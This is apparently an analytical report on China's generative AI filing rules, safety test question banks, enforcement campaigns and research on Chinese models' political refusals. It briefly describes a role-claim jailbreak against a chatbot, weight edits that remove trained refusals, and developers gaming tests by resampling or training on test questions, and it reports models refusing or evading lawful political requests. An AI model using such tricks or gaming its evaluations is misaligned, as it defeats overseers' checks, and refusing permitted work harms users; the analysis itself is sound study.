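Neither tool has a pass mark of its own, which is a weakness because developers use both to grade training data and the model's answers. A classifier that misses half the violations makes a model look safer than it is. The manual samples provide some protection, since people may notice violations the classifier missed.

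For models that run on a device, such as those in the phone services the CAC cleared in July 2026, GB/T 45654-2025 also calls for a security module on the device. The module checks output against a keyword library, keeps logs and updates its keywords when the device is online.

### The three question banks

The developer then writes three sets of test questions and updates them at least once a month. The questions must cover every language the service supports and every type of content it generates.

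| Question bank | Minimum size | Required coverage | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General content | 2,000 | All 31 risks: 50 questions for each political or discrimination risk, 20 for each other risk | 1,000 graded by hand, 1,000 by technical tools | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks, in both samples |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | The 17 political and discrimination risks, 20 questions each | 300 | The model refuses at least 95% |
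| Questions to answer | 500 | 13 subjects, 20 questions each | 300 | The model refuses no more than 5% |

The 90% mark applies to the model's output before any filter changes or blocks it, so a company cannot pass this test by placing a strict filter on an unsafe model. This may be why the Guangzhou guide asks for a test account without the extra moderation.

The bank of questions that the model is expected to answer covers China's political system, beliefs, national image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, along with gender, age, occupation and health. The model must answer most of these questions, so it cannot simply refuse anything that sounds political, which would otherwise be the easiest way to pass. The general test separately checks whether its answers are acceptable. However, the developer writes the questions and can choose fairly harmless ones.

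A model built for one field, such as law or medicine, may leave out subjects unrelated to that field. Questions on those subjects then go into the bank of questions to refuse.

News reports sometimes confuse these tests. 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence will be tested with 2,000 questions it must not answer* applies the 95% refusal requirement to the bank of 2,000 questions, which is used to test whether answers are safe. The requirement applies to the bank of 500 questions.

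### What a sample of 300 questions can establish

In the refusal test, the model must refuse at least 285 of 300 questions. It can answer 15 of them and still pass.

Suppose a model refuses 93% of all questions of this kind. It will answer 21 out of 300 on average, but the number varies from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of about 4.4. The probability that it answers 15 or fewer, and so passes, follows from the binomial distribution:

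$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=0}^{15} \binom{300}{k}\, 0.07^{k}\, 0.93^{300-k} \approx 0.10$$

The same calculation for other refusal rates gives:

| True refusal rate | Average number answered, out of 300 | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 0.1% |
| 93% | 21 | 10% |
| 95% | 15 | 57% |
| 97% | 9 | 98% |

The test is therefore good at telling a 90% model from a 97% model, but luck matters a lot for models between those rates. A model exactly at the threshold fails more than four times in ten. To pass reliably, a developer has to aim for about 97%.

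Developers can weaken the test by repeating it, because the standard does not limit how often they may draw a new sample of questions. A model that responds acceptably 93% of the time has a better than even chance of passing at least once in seven tries. If a company reports only its best result, officials cannot tell whether the model passed on the first try or after several failures.

The calculation also assumes that the 300 questions are a random sample of what users might ask, but they come from a bank that the developer wrote. GB/T 45654-2025 suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again, and it does not require developers to keep any questions out of training. A high score may therefore be partly due to the model having learned the test questions.

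A model can also meet the overall refusal threshold while failing completely on one risk, because no risk has its own pass mark. For example, a bank of 500 questions that the model should refuse might include only the minimum of 20 on inciting separatism. A model that answered all 20 and refused the rest would have a refusal rate of 96%, which is above the threshold.

The tests are simple questions and answers. Bit Wise notes that they include no red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to trick a model into giving answers it should refuse. In Bit Wise's invented example, a chatbot refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests but answers when the user claims to be researching foreign misinformation. Bit Wise says such simple tricks do not work on commercial Chinese models in practice, partly because companies also monitor what users type and what the model produces. The standard requires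 this monitoring, including for adversarial attacks, but does not specify how many attacks it must stop.

Passing is decent evidence that a model refuses most questions like those in the question bank when asked directly, but it gives very little evidence of how the model responds to a user determined to get an answer.

### Which risks get the strictest checks

The tests focus most on political content and discrimination. These are the only risks that the keyword library and the bank of questions the model should refuse have to cover. Each also needs 50 questions in the general bank, while a risk such as breach of privacy needs 20.

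Bit Wise concludes that political censorship is the bottom line of the standard. The numbers mostly support this, though discrimination gets nearly the same treatment. Both have the same minimum number of questions per risk, and political content ranks higher only in the keyword library, which has 200 words for each political risk and 100 for each discrimination risk.

The tests do not cover dangerous capabilities. TC260-003 told providers in one sentence to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons, but it included no test for any of these. The May 2024 draft dropped the sentence, and the final standard does not mention these dangers.

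A question about making a chemical weapon could still count under one of the broader risks, such as endangering national security, but a developer can meet every minimum without writing one. If the model refused such a question, that would show only that it declined to answer, not whether it has the knowledge. The tests are even less suited to detecting self-replication, because it concerns what a system does rather than what it writes in reply to a question.

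The final text adds a duty to inspect models regularly for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input can trigger, but it prescribes no method for finding them.

### Self-testing and the regulators' own tests

Developers run all these tests themselves or hire an outside agency. In 2024 almost none hired one, according to industry insiders cited by Bit Wise. By late 2025 a small industry of agencies was helping companies prepare. 9to5Mac, citing the Wall Street Journal, compares this help to coaching for the SAT, the American college entrance exam.

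Officials then run their own tests. Euronews (2024), citing the Financial Times, reported that CAC officials tested models from ByteDance, Alibaba and start-ups on political topics and on Xi Jinping. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* quotes a similar account from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, in which specialised CAC teams checked for high rates of "appropriate responses" to politically sensitive queries.

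Nobody outside the process knows the questions or pass marks for the official tests. The lawyers who spoke to Bit Wise in 2024 agreed that the tests focus on content, and some had heard that the CAC outsources them to other organisations, which they could not name.

Provincial offices also often expect higher scores than the standard requires, according to NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services and so has some interest in making the process sound demanding. Bit Wise reports that NetEase recommends a general bank of 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000, and a refusal rate of at least 97% instead of 95%.

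If an office insisted on the higher mark of 97% in a sample of 300 questions, a model whose true refusal rate is 97% would pass only about 59% of the time. To pass reliably, the company would need a model that refuses nearly everything in the bank but still answers at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to answer.

### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

GB/T 45654-2025 is only a recommended standard, and its question banks, sample sizes and refusal thresholds are in an appendix labelled "for reference". The main text contains only a few of the numbers, including the 5% limit for data sources and the 90% threshold for answers.

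Jia Kai (贾开), a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who is also on the list of drafters, made the same point in *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平*, a policy paper on safety assessment. He writes that TC260-003 is not mandatory and that its effect depends on how regulators, developers and outside assessors use it.

In practice, regulators use the standard to decide filings. Its introduction states that it supports filing and registration, and it supplies the detail that Article 17 of the Interim Measures left out. A company that follows the standard produces three of the filing documents: the keyword list, the test questions and the annotation rules. A company that ignored the standard would not break the law but would struggle to get a filing number.

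The ideological test for chatbots that took effect in November 2025 was legally a recommendation. From a company's point of view, though, *China is worried AI threatens party rule* (Woo, 2025) is right that Beijing "formalized" the test that month.

Under TC260-003, a company could report that it did not meet a requirement, and either prove that another measure worked equally well or explain how it would comply later. The final standard is less flexible on this point, with only two possible results for each item, compliant or non-compliant.

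A company can break the law even if its model meets the standard. A model can pass the general test with up to 10% of its sampled answers containing one of the 31 risks, but Article 4 of the Interim Measures completely prohibits the content it lists. If such an answer reaches a user, the company may have broken the Measures.

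## Labels, inspections and penalties after launch in China

A provider's duties continue after it receives a filing number. It must show the model's name and number, report changes within ten working days, and monitor what users type and what the model produces. If illegal content appears, Article 14 of the Interim Measures requires the provider to stop generating and transmitting it, correct the model through measures such as further training, and report to the authorities. The provider must also warn, restrict or cut off users who use the service to break the law.

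GB/T 45654-2025 calls for a new safety assessment after an important update to a model. The provider runs this assessment itself, which may be why new model versions often go online under an old filing number.

Adding a function, switching the underlying model or changing how a service is offered after launch may require an amended filing, according to *企业AI备案了吗？* (2026), a lawyers' guide to filing practice. A registered app may need a full filing if its owner retrains the model so heavily that it becomes a separate model under the owner's control. No public rule specifies how much fine-tuning would trigger that requirement.

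Providers also have to report incidents. According to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a review of the year's rules, most network operators have four hours to tell the provincial CAC office about a relatively serious cybersecurity incident. A separate TC260 guide for generative AI calls for an immediate report if serious incidents, such as large data leaks, happen five times within 24 hours, affect more than 10,000 users or might cause social harm.

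### Visible labels, hidden labels and the platforms' part

The labelling measures, in force since September 2025, apply to services that generate content and platforms that spread it. Under the CAC's *Notice on Issuing the Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content* (2025), the generating service adds two labels. People can see or hear the visible label, such as the words "generated by AI" on a picture. The hidden label, in the file's metadata, records that the content is AI-generated, who provided the service and the content's reference number.

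Users can ask for a copy without the visible label. The service may supply it if the user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling, but the service must keep a record of the recipient for at least six months.

Platforms must check the metadata of uploaded files and give users a way to declare AI content. The notice they add depends on what they find:

| What the platform finds | What its notice tells viewers |
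|---|---|
| A hidden label in the metadata | The content is AI-generated |
| No hidden label, but the uploader declares AI content | The content may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected to be AI-generated |

The third case, in which the platform has to rely on its own detection software, is the hardest. Anyone who wants to hide a picture's origin can easily remove the hidden label by taking a screenshot, which doesn't carry over the original file's metadata. Hidden labels also work only if platforms can read each other's. In Shanghai, the regulator helped set up an alliance in which more than 30 companies test this, according to Mondaq's review.

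The CAC announced its first large batch of labelling cases on 25 November 2025, less than three months after the measures took effect. Bird & Bird's *China TMT*, a law firm newsletter, lists the failures. Some services had added no visible label or had left it out of exported files, and others had missing or misplaced hidden labels. Some platforms did not check metadata. The CAC summoned the companies, set deadlines for corrections and removed apps from stores.

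In April 2026, China also penalized ByteDance, one of its largest technology companies, for failing to label AI-generated content. TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI generated content* (2026) names the video editor CapCut, the character chatbot Maoxiang and the image and video generator Dreamina. etnet reported that the penalties were a summons, a correction order, a warning and strict treatment of the staff responsible. Neither report mentions a fine.

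### From app-store checks to suspension

Enforcement usually becomes more severe in roughly this order, though officials can skip steps:

1. App stores check an app before listing it. During the 2026 campaign, Huawei's store added a special review of filings and labels, and Xinhua reports that stores also rechecked apps they had already listed.
2. Officials summon the company's managers for a formal talk (约谈) and tell them what to fix.
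3. They issue a warning or a correction order with a deadline.
4. They have the app removed from stores or shut down the website.
5. They fine the company.
6. They suspend the service.

The Interim Measures contain no fines of their own. The April 2023 draft included fines, but the final text dropped them, as PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) explains. Where no other law sets a penalty, officials first press the company to correct the violation, and they order a suspension if it refuses or the violation is serious. They can fine a company only under another statute, most often the Cybersecurity Law.

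The amended version of that law took effect on 1 January 2026. Article 20, its new AI clause, also provides for state support for training data and computing infrastructure, but it creates no offence that an AI company could commit. The amendment's changes to penalties probably matter more in practice, because they raised the maximum fine for network operators to 10 million yuan (about US$1.4 million) in the most serious cases.

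Fines seem to be much rarer than summonses. In the second quarter of 2025, according to MLex, authorities in one province summoned 87 online platforms, issued 19 warnings, fined 12 operators, had 42 apps removed from stores and closed 27 websites. These figures cover all internet enforcement, including but not limited to AI cases.

Some published fines in AI cases are based on laws other than AI rules. The market regulator fined a Shanghai company 62,692.70 yuan under the Anti-Unfair Competition Law for passing off its WeChat service as the official Chinese version of ChatGPT, according to Sia.az's *China fines firms for fake ChatGPT and DeepSeek services*.

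### The 2025 and 2026 campaigns

The CAC ran campaigns against AI misuse in both years as part of an annual series called Qinglang ("clear and bright"). Each campaign had two phases. The first dealt mainly with AI products, including unfiled models and missing labels, and the second with uses of AI such as spreading rumours or impersonating celebrities.

The 2025 figures below come from MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025). The 2026 figures come from *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社 that covers both phases.

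| | 2025, first phase | 2026, first phase | 2026, second phase, to 2 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI products, websites and apps | over 3,500 | over 14,000 | over 2,400 |
| Items of content removed | over 960,000 | over 6 million | over 5.61 million |
| Accounts punished | nearly 3,700 | over 26,000 | over 49,000 |

In the first phase of 2026, officials also removed more than 1,300 AI-related goods from sale and took down nine open-source datasets. They acted against four times as many products as in the same phase a year earlier and removed about six times as much content. AI use also grew a lot over that year, so the increase doesn't prove that enforcement became stricter. The CAC does not break down the 14,000 products by violation, so it is unclear how many lacked a filing.

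### Services punished for operating without filing

In the best-documented case, a small one from 2024, the CAC's Chongqing branch publicly named Nanchuan District Rongcheng Network Technology Studio, which ran more than ten websites and had offered access to ChatGPT without a safety assessment. Officials summoned the studio's representatives and ordered them to disable the access immediately, according to Feng's *China names and shames agents offering unauthorised access to ChatGPT*. MLex reported that Chongqing penalised three AI providers in that half-year for illegally offering generative AI.

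Later cases look similar. In March 2026, the regulator in Wuxi, Jiangsu province, summoned a company that had neither registered its AI application nor carried out the required safety evaluation, according to MLex. Digital Policy Alert recorded that the CAC's ten model cases of September 2025 included one involving a Zhejiang technology company and the safety assessment for deep synthesis.

In both the Chongqing and Wuxi cases, the known sanction was a summons, accompanied in Chongqing by an order to stop. For a small company that launches without a filing, losing the product therefore seems to be a much bigger risk than the fine.

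### The rule on companion services

China's general rules did little to address emotional dependence on chatbots that act as friends or lovers, though regulators could use the content rules against vulgar output. In June 2025, Shanghai's regulator summoned the company behind Zhumengdao (筑梦岛), a character chat app, because its virtual characters had produced vulgar content.

The CAC published a draft of the Interim Measures on human-like interaction services in December 2025. It issued the final version with four other bodies on 10 April 2026, and the measures took effect on 15 July. Because the five bodies issued them as a decree (No. 21, according to the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation), they have firmer legal rank than the labelling measures.

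The rule covers services that simulate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide ongoing emotional interaction. It does not cover customer service bots, question-and-answer tools, work assistants, or education and research services. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes the main duties.

Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or family members. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for any other companion service. Providers must identify minors and move them to a special mode with time limits. Parents can receive safety alerts, read summaries of their child's use, block particular characters and limit spending.

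If a user shows extreme emotions, the service must respond with calming content and encourage the user to seek help. If a life is at risk, for example because the user talks about suicide, the provider must intervene and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact. The service must remind users who show signs of dependence that they are reading AI output, and notify them after every two hours of continuous use. The rule also bans manipulating users emotionally or obstructing those who want to leave.

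A provider must assess safety before launch, after major technical changes, and when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The provincial CAC office reviews the assessment reports every year. These rules are much more specific than the general duty to reassess after an "important" update.

The drafters changed the text substantially between December and April. aisafetychina's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), a newsletter issue from the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, concludes that the final text is easier on industry but stricter on child protection. The table combines the newsletter's comparison with Bird & Bird's summary of the draft and Latham & Watkins' account of the final text.

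| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Emotional interaction | Ongoing emotional interaction, with everyday tools excluded |
| User in danger | A human takes over the conversation | The provider intervenes as necessary and calls a contact |
| Companions for minors | Allowed with a guardian's consent | Virtual partners and relatives banned, consent for other services under 14 |
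| Minor mode | One | Several, by age group |
| Elderly users | No simulation of their relatives | Guidance, risk warnings and prompt help |
| Training on conversations | Separate consent for all interaction data | Separate consent for sensitive personal information |

The change on human takeover is probably the most important for companies. Under the earlier wording, a service with millions of users would have needed trained staff on call around the clock. The softer wording makes the rule workable, but it also lets the provider decide what counts as a "necessary" intervention.

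Lawyers disagree about whether the rules cover services offered from abroad. Jia Weiheng and Long Jiwei of Han Kun, in their 2026 comment on the draft, thought the wording could include them. Latham & Watkins consider this unlikely under the final text because, unlike the 2023 Interim Measures, it does not mention foreign providers.

Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (董慧娟、汪彬, 2026) criticise the final rule in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*. They find its key concepts and the position of the regulated parties unclear, and its single criterion for defining vulnerable groups too crude. They want regulators to consider users' mental state as well. This is a fair point, since a lonely 30-year-old may be at more risk from a virtual partner than many 17-year-olds.

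The fines are low. Where no other law sets a penalty, a provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, pays 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. If the violation endangers life or health and causes harm, the maximum is 200,000 yuan, about US$30,000. An order to stop registering new users would do far more damage to a large company.

### Where enforcement is thin or uneven

Enforcement depends heavily on the province. TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) reported in June that platforms under Shanghai's regulator had removed more than 820,000 posts and about 2,700 AI agents. The national totals later that month were 960,000 items and 3,500 products. If the two counts use the same definitions, Shanghai alone accounted for about 85% of the content and 77% of the products. The large platforms based there may explain part of its share.

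Provinces also use different methods. In 2026, Jiangsu opened a channel for public complaints, Zhejiang had companies retest their models, and Guangdong combined technical checks with on-site supervision, according to the CAC's statement on the first phase. Few provinces publish their own figures. When Shanghai did so in 2026, MLex's *China's financial hub details AI cleanup under Beijing's enforcement drive* called it a rare glimpse of how the campaign works locally.

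The strongest evidence of weak compliance comes from 2026, when the Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau had local police inspect models and services that companies had already filed or registered. Global Times' *Chinese police find AI training data problems at over 60% of firms* (2026) reported that more than 60% of the companies had problems with the sources, annotation or use of training data. One leading developer had left its annotators' qualifications and training entirely to suppliers and knew nothing about either, although the safety standard makes the developer responsible for both. More than 200 services had not complied with the multi-level protection scheme, China's basic grading system for cybersecurity.

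The inspectors also found that many companies still believed the model supplier's filing covered their own app. ITHome's *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026) quotes the bureau's response that filing is "an admission procedure, not proof of safety". The word "admission" is awkward for a procedure that is supposed to be record-keeping. The bureau also thought most operators put their resources into reducing wrong output from their models and had no verifiable control over where data goes. The pre-launch tests reward that priority, because their pass marks for the finished model concern only its answers.

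## What the filing rules have done to models and companies

The tests before filing concentrate on a model's answers about Chinese politics, so any effect on models should be easiest to see there. Since 2023, researchers have asked Chinese and foreign models political questions and found large differences. The effect on companies is much harder to measure because the CAC publishes which companies completed a filing but nothing about those that waited, gave up or never tried.

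### How often Chinese models refuse political questions

In the best-known comparison, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, usually asking each model every question 100 times. They wrote the questions in June 2023, drawing on Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that censors had removed from social media.

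When asked questions in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models, from OpenAI's GPT and Meta's Llama families, refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

Pan and Xu also counted answers that missed the key facts completely. DeepSeek gave such answers about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. BaiChuan's error rate was only about 8%, but it may have avoided many errors by refusing most questions.

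Most of those models are now obsolete. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6. It used 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the place and the name of the government. The table shows the share of requests that each group of models refused in English.

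| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86% | 24% | 29% |
| Four American models | 23% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models, one from each country | 37% | 22% | 22% |

Kimi, for example, wrote a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but when the request named Chinese cities, it refused and pointed the user to official channels.

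The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse requests to mobilise people in support of the government (54%) than requests that criticised the government without mobilising anyone (42%). Earlier research found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors tolerated a fair amount of criticism but removed posts that might lead people to organise. The models are less selective than those censors, since they also refuse many requests that only criticise.

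All the rates above come from questions that researchers chose because they were sensitive. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) covers a much broader range of topics and reports that DeepSeek refused 2.5% of the time in English and 2.7% in Chinese. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), eight models from Chinese providers refused only 18 times in 23,736 attempts. Fifteen of those refusals came from three DeepSeek models, on the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping.

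An ordinary user will therefore rarely get a refusal, but one can come unexpectedly. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

### Chinese prompts and English prompts

Every model that Pan and Xu tested in both languages refused more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.

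Later studies found less consistent results. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, the gap between requests set in China and requests set abroad fell from 62 percentage points to about 20. The models had partly switched from refusing to evading. About 23% of their political answers in Chinese redirected the user or hedged heavily without refusing outright, compared with 2% in English. Pan and Xu detected refusals by looking for phrases such as "sorry" or "I cannot" in short answers, which would miss most long evasions.

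*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) covers nine models that take images as well as text. With Chinese prompts, the share of answers that followed the state's framing rose by 3 to 26 percentage points in all nine, including those from outside China, while refusals were slightly rarer overall.

Even the script a question is written in can affect a model's answer. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) reports that in one test on Taiwan's sovereignty, Kimi K3 passed all ten questions in Traditional characters, which Taiwan uses, but only one in Simplified characters, which mainland China uses.

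Prompting in Chinese tends to move answers towards the official position but doesn't reliably produce more refusals, so a study that counts only refusals can miss most of the effect.

### Regulation or training data

Chinese censors have been deleting political material from the internet for decades, and models learn from what remains. A Chinese model might therefore handle these questions badly even if no rule applied to AI. Pan and Xu tried three ways of separating the effect of this earlier censorship from the effect of the AI rules.

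They first compared each model's refusals in Chinese and English. If Chinese training text caused the refusals, switching to English should have removed most of them, but it didn't. This is decent evidence against that explanation, though a model could carry over to English what it learned from Chinese text.

Chinese and American models differed much less on 30 less sensitive questions. This is evidence against a general lack of skill or money at Chinese companies as the cause of the larger differences on sensitive questions. It is weaker evidence against training data as the cause, because censors remove sensitive material in particular, so gaps in the data would also be concentrated on sensitive topics.

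The study also compared release dates. ChatGLM, which had a refusal rate of only 10%, was the only Chinese model tested in a version that predated the Interim Measures. The other three came later and refused at least three times as often. But ChatGLM is a single model, and it came out of a university, so its developers may have had different priorities from the start.

Pan and Xu say their study can't establish that regulation caused the refusals. Liu and colleagues say the same of theirs, but they rule out the possibility that the models mistook political criticism for mobilisation. When asked to classify requests instead of carrying them out, three of the four Chinese models correctly labelled political criticism as non-mobilising 95% of the time, yet they still refused to produce it. That leaves cautious developers, side effects of ordinary safety training, and training data as possible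 causes.

The American models refused 23% of requests set in China and almost none set elsewhere, even though their developers don't need Chinese filings for them. Some of these refusals may reflect caution about users who could get into trouble, and some may come from shared training data. Fortune (2026) describes a study in *Nature* that found Chinese propaganda in CulturaX, an open dataset for training language models. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* reports evidence of such bias in every model tested.

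Comparisons between countries also rest on very few models. Liu and colleagues compared political requests with equally harmful non-political ones and found that the gap between Chinese and American models' refusal rates was 18 points larger for the political requests. But when they randomly assigned the labels "Chinese" and "American" to the eight models, they got a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time. The difference disappeared when they excluded GPT-4o and Gemini.

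Regulation is still the most likely reason for a good part of the refusals. The safety standard requires models to refuse a high share of certain political questions, and companies train their models to pass. But Chinese law already required companies to filter content before model filing existed, as *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Abolishing the filing procedure alone might therefore change the models' answers very little.

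Researchers could run a cleaner test by asking one model the same questions before its first filing submission and after its approval. They could also compare the Chinese version of a product with a version that the same company offers only abroad, which needs no filing. The CAC could run an even better test, since applicants give it some accounts with the extra moderation switched on and others with it switched off.

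### The model and the filters around it

A user who gets no answer can't easily tell whether the model refused or a separate filter stopped the exchange. The distinction matters for open-weight models because a downloaded copy runs without the company's filter but keeps the behaviour that the developer trained into its parameters.

Some filters are easy to recognise. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), a test of DeepSeek-R1 on 646 sensitive topics, DeepSeek's API sometimes returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk". The refusals about Kweichow Moutai came with the same message. An intermediary can hide such a filter, so researchers need to report how they accessed a model as well as which one they tested.

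*InfoOps Bench* (2026) includes 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, for example that the military violently suppressed the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Kimi K3 complied 64 percentage points less often with requests about these claims than with harmless political ones. Its developer, Moonshot, blocked 55 of 200 such prompts at the API before the model could answer. Those blocks can explain at most 28 of the 64 points, so the rest must come from the model or from a less obvious filter.

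DeepSeek V4 Flash dropped even more, from 96% to 18%. But ten of the nineteen models in the benchmark dropped by less than 10 points.

Other evidence suggests that this behavior is built into the models' parameters. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* cites work by Naseh and colleagues, who found that DeepSeek-R1's refusals persist across languages and carry over to smaller models trained on its output. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), researchers located an internal feature in DeepSeek-R1 and another in Qwen3 that they associate with alignment to the Chinese government.

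Users can remove some of this censorship. Independent groups have edited R1's parameters so that it answers sensitive questions and still does about as well on benchmarks, according to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026). But *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* shows that editing out refusals doesn't remove the bias about Taiwan that depends on the script, so an edited model can still repeat the official line.

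### Who appears in the filing records

In *China's AI Landscape*, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab analysed more than 6,000 records of generative AI filings up to November 2025. Qian argues that the filings don't fit the common picture of a centrally planned race.

Private companies have dominated the filings since 2023, both in developing models and in deploying models that others built. State-owned companies appear much less often. The telecoms operators China Mobile and China Telecom had three models and five models respectively, and the IT group Inspur had seven. Public hospitals had deployed five medical assistants, and state-controlled banks had deployed seven customer-service assistants. But military projects and companies' internal systems don't need a filing, so the state's share of all Chinese AI could be larger than its share of the filings.

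Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang account for over 80% of the models and deployments in the records, and the top three account for over 60%.

Qian's dates help explain why filings accelerated in mid-2025. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. New deployments surged about three months later, and newly developed models about six months later. Qian says review usually takes two to three months for deployments and two to five months for developed models, so the timing of both surges roughly fits companies hurrying to use R1 or compete with it.

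The records also omit much of the leading companies' work because new versions seldom get their own entries. Qian found that these companies' filings slowed in 2025, even though they constantly released new versions that year.

### Subsidies that reward the filing itself

Dozens of cities in the five leading provinces pay companies a one-off reward of 500,000 to 5 million yuan for each completed filing, according to Qian. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan (about US$715,000) between 2023 and 2025. That is more than the start-up MiniMax reported spending on rented computing power to train its M1 model (about US$535,000).

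The subsidies also cover algorithm filing. Pi and colleagues note that Shenzhen pays up to 1 million yuan per algorithm. The temptation to inflate the number of filings is probably greater with algorithms, since the procedure is easier and one product can have several entries.

Officials have their own reasons to want a high number of filed models. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) write that superiors judge regional leaders partly on innovation output. Local governments often cite the number of filed models as a measure of that output.

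If a subsidy draws a company to Xuhui from another city, Shanghai's count goes up and the other city's goes down, but the national total stays the same. The total grows only if the subsidy leads a company to file a model it would not otherwise have filed. Qian suspects that some entries are mainly a response to the incentives but doesn't estimate how many. A rough estimate could come from comparing the change in Xuhui's filings after it raised its rewards with the change in districts that kept theirs the same.

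Many filed models are also adaptations of others. Beijing had 201 filed models by January 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026). Companies had developed 92 of them independently and fine-tuned the other 109 from models already filed.

The counts are therefore good evidence of who has entered the public market, roughly when, and for what purpose, but poor evidence of how capable the models are or how much innovation a city produces. Comparisons between cities with different subsidies are especially unreliable.

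### Delay and the cost of entry

Filing seems to take most companies months rather than years. Officials in Beijing said in February 2026 that one-on-one guidance had cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press's *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). It is unclear whether that figure includes time spent preparing or revising the file.

A company that fails its filing and has to start again may need about a year before it can launch, according to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*. One consultancy quoted there prepares the documents in 15 working days, expects the review to take about four months and promises a full refund if the filing fails. The refund offer suggests that most of its clients pass.

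Filing was probably harder in the early years. Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024) cites a Wall Street Journal report that companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, at least ten times the minimum in the current standard. Euronews reported that one company told the Financial Times its model had failed the first round for unclear reasons and passed later after some guesswork.

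The filing rules probably burden newcomers most. An established company usually waits only once, because its filing number also covers later models. A start-up has to wait before its first public product can earn anything, and it has fewer staff to write the documents. But a subsidy of several million yuan could easily exceed what a small company spends on the paperwork.

The number of serious competitors has fallen. Graylin and colleagues saw far fewer models at the 2026 conference than the more than 100 on show a year earlier, although the number of filed services more than doubled over roughly the same period. Factors other than filing may explain the decline. Chinese users pay little for text models, according to the same account, and advanced chips are scarce. Osawa, who covered the stock market listings of MiniMax and its rival Zhipu, describes how smaller AI firms struggle when they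 have no older, profitable business to support them.

Foreign companies have had a slower start. In November 2025, a Mercedes-Benz voice assistant became the first model from a foreign-invested company to complete filing in Beijing, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025). The assistant uses a ByteDance model. Domestic developers clearly benefit from the absence of foreign chatbots, but China started blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, before the Interim Measures existed.

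Even Apple's long wait for approval of its AI features had no obvious effect on its sales in China. iPhone shipments there rose 24.4% in the second quarter of 2026, just before the approval, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Finally Cleared to Launch in China* (2026), though they might have risen faster with the features.

### Did the rules hold companies back or give them certainty?

*Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) presents the registration process as proof that strict central regulation can slow innovation and growth, but it only describes the steps and doesn't measure any slowdown. Developers at the 2026 conference told Graylin and colleagues that the existing rules are burdensome. Their complaint is fairly weak evidence because companies nearly everywhere say this about regulation.

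The industry's growth is a reasonable objection to the strongest version of this view, since Chinese developers now make the leading open-weight models despite the rules. But the industry might have grown faster without them. Success abroad is an especially poor test of the rules' effect, because foreign users can download a model whether or not its developer has completed a filing. According to Stanford HAI, these users chose DeepSeek's models because the models were free, adaptable and cheap to run.

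The strength of the industry may also affect how strict the rules are. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that Chinese AI policy has moved in cycles, driven mainly by leaders' confidence in the country's technology and by economic growth. If officials relax the rules when companies struggle and tighten them when companies do well, strict rules will coincide with a strong industry even if the rules do some harm to it.

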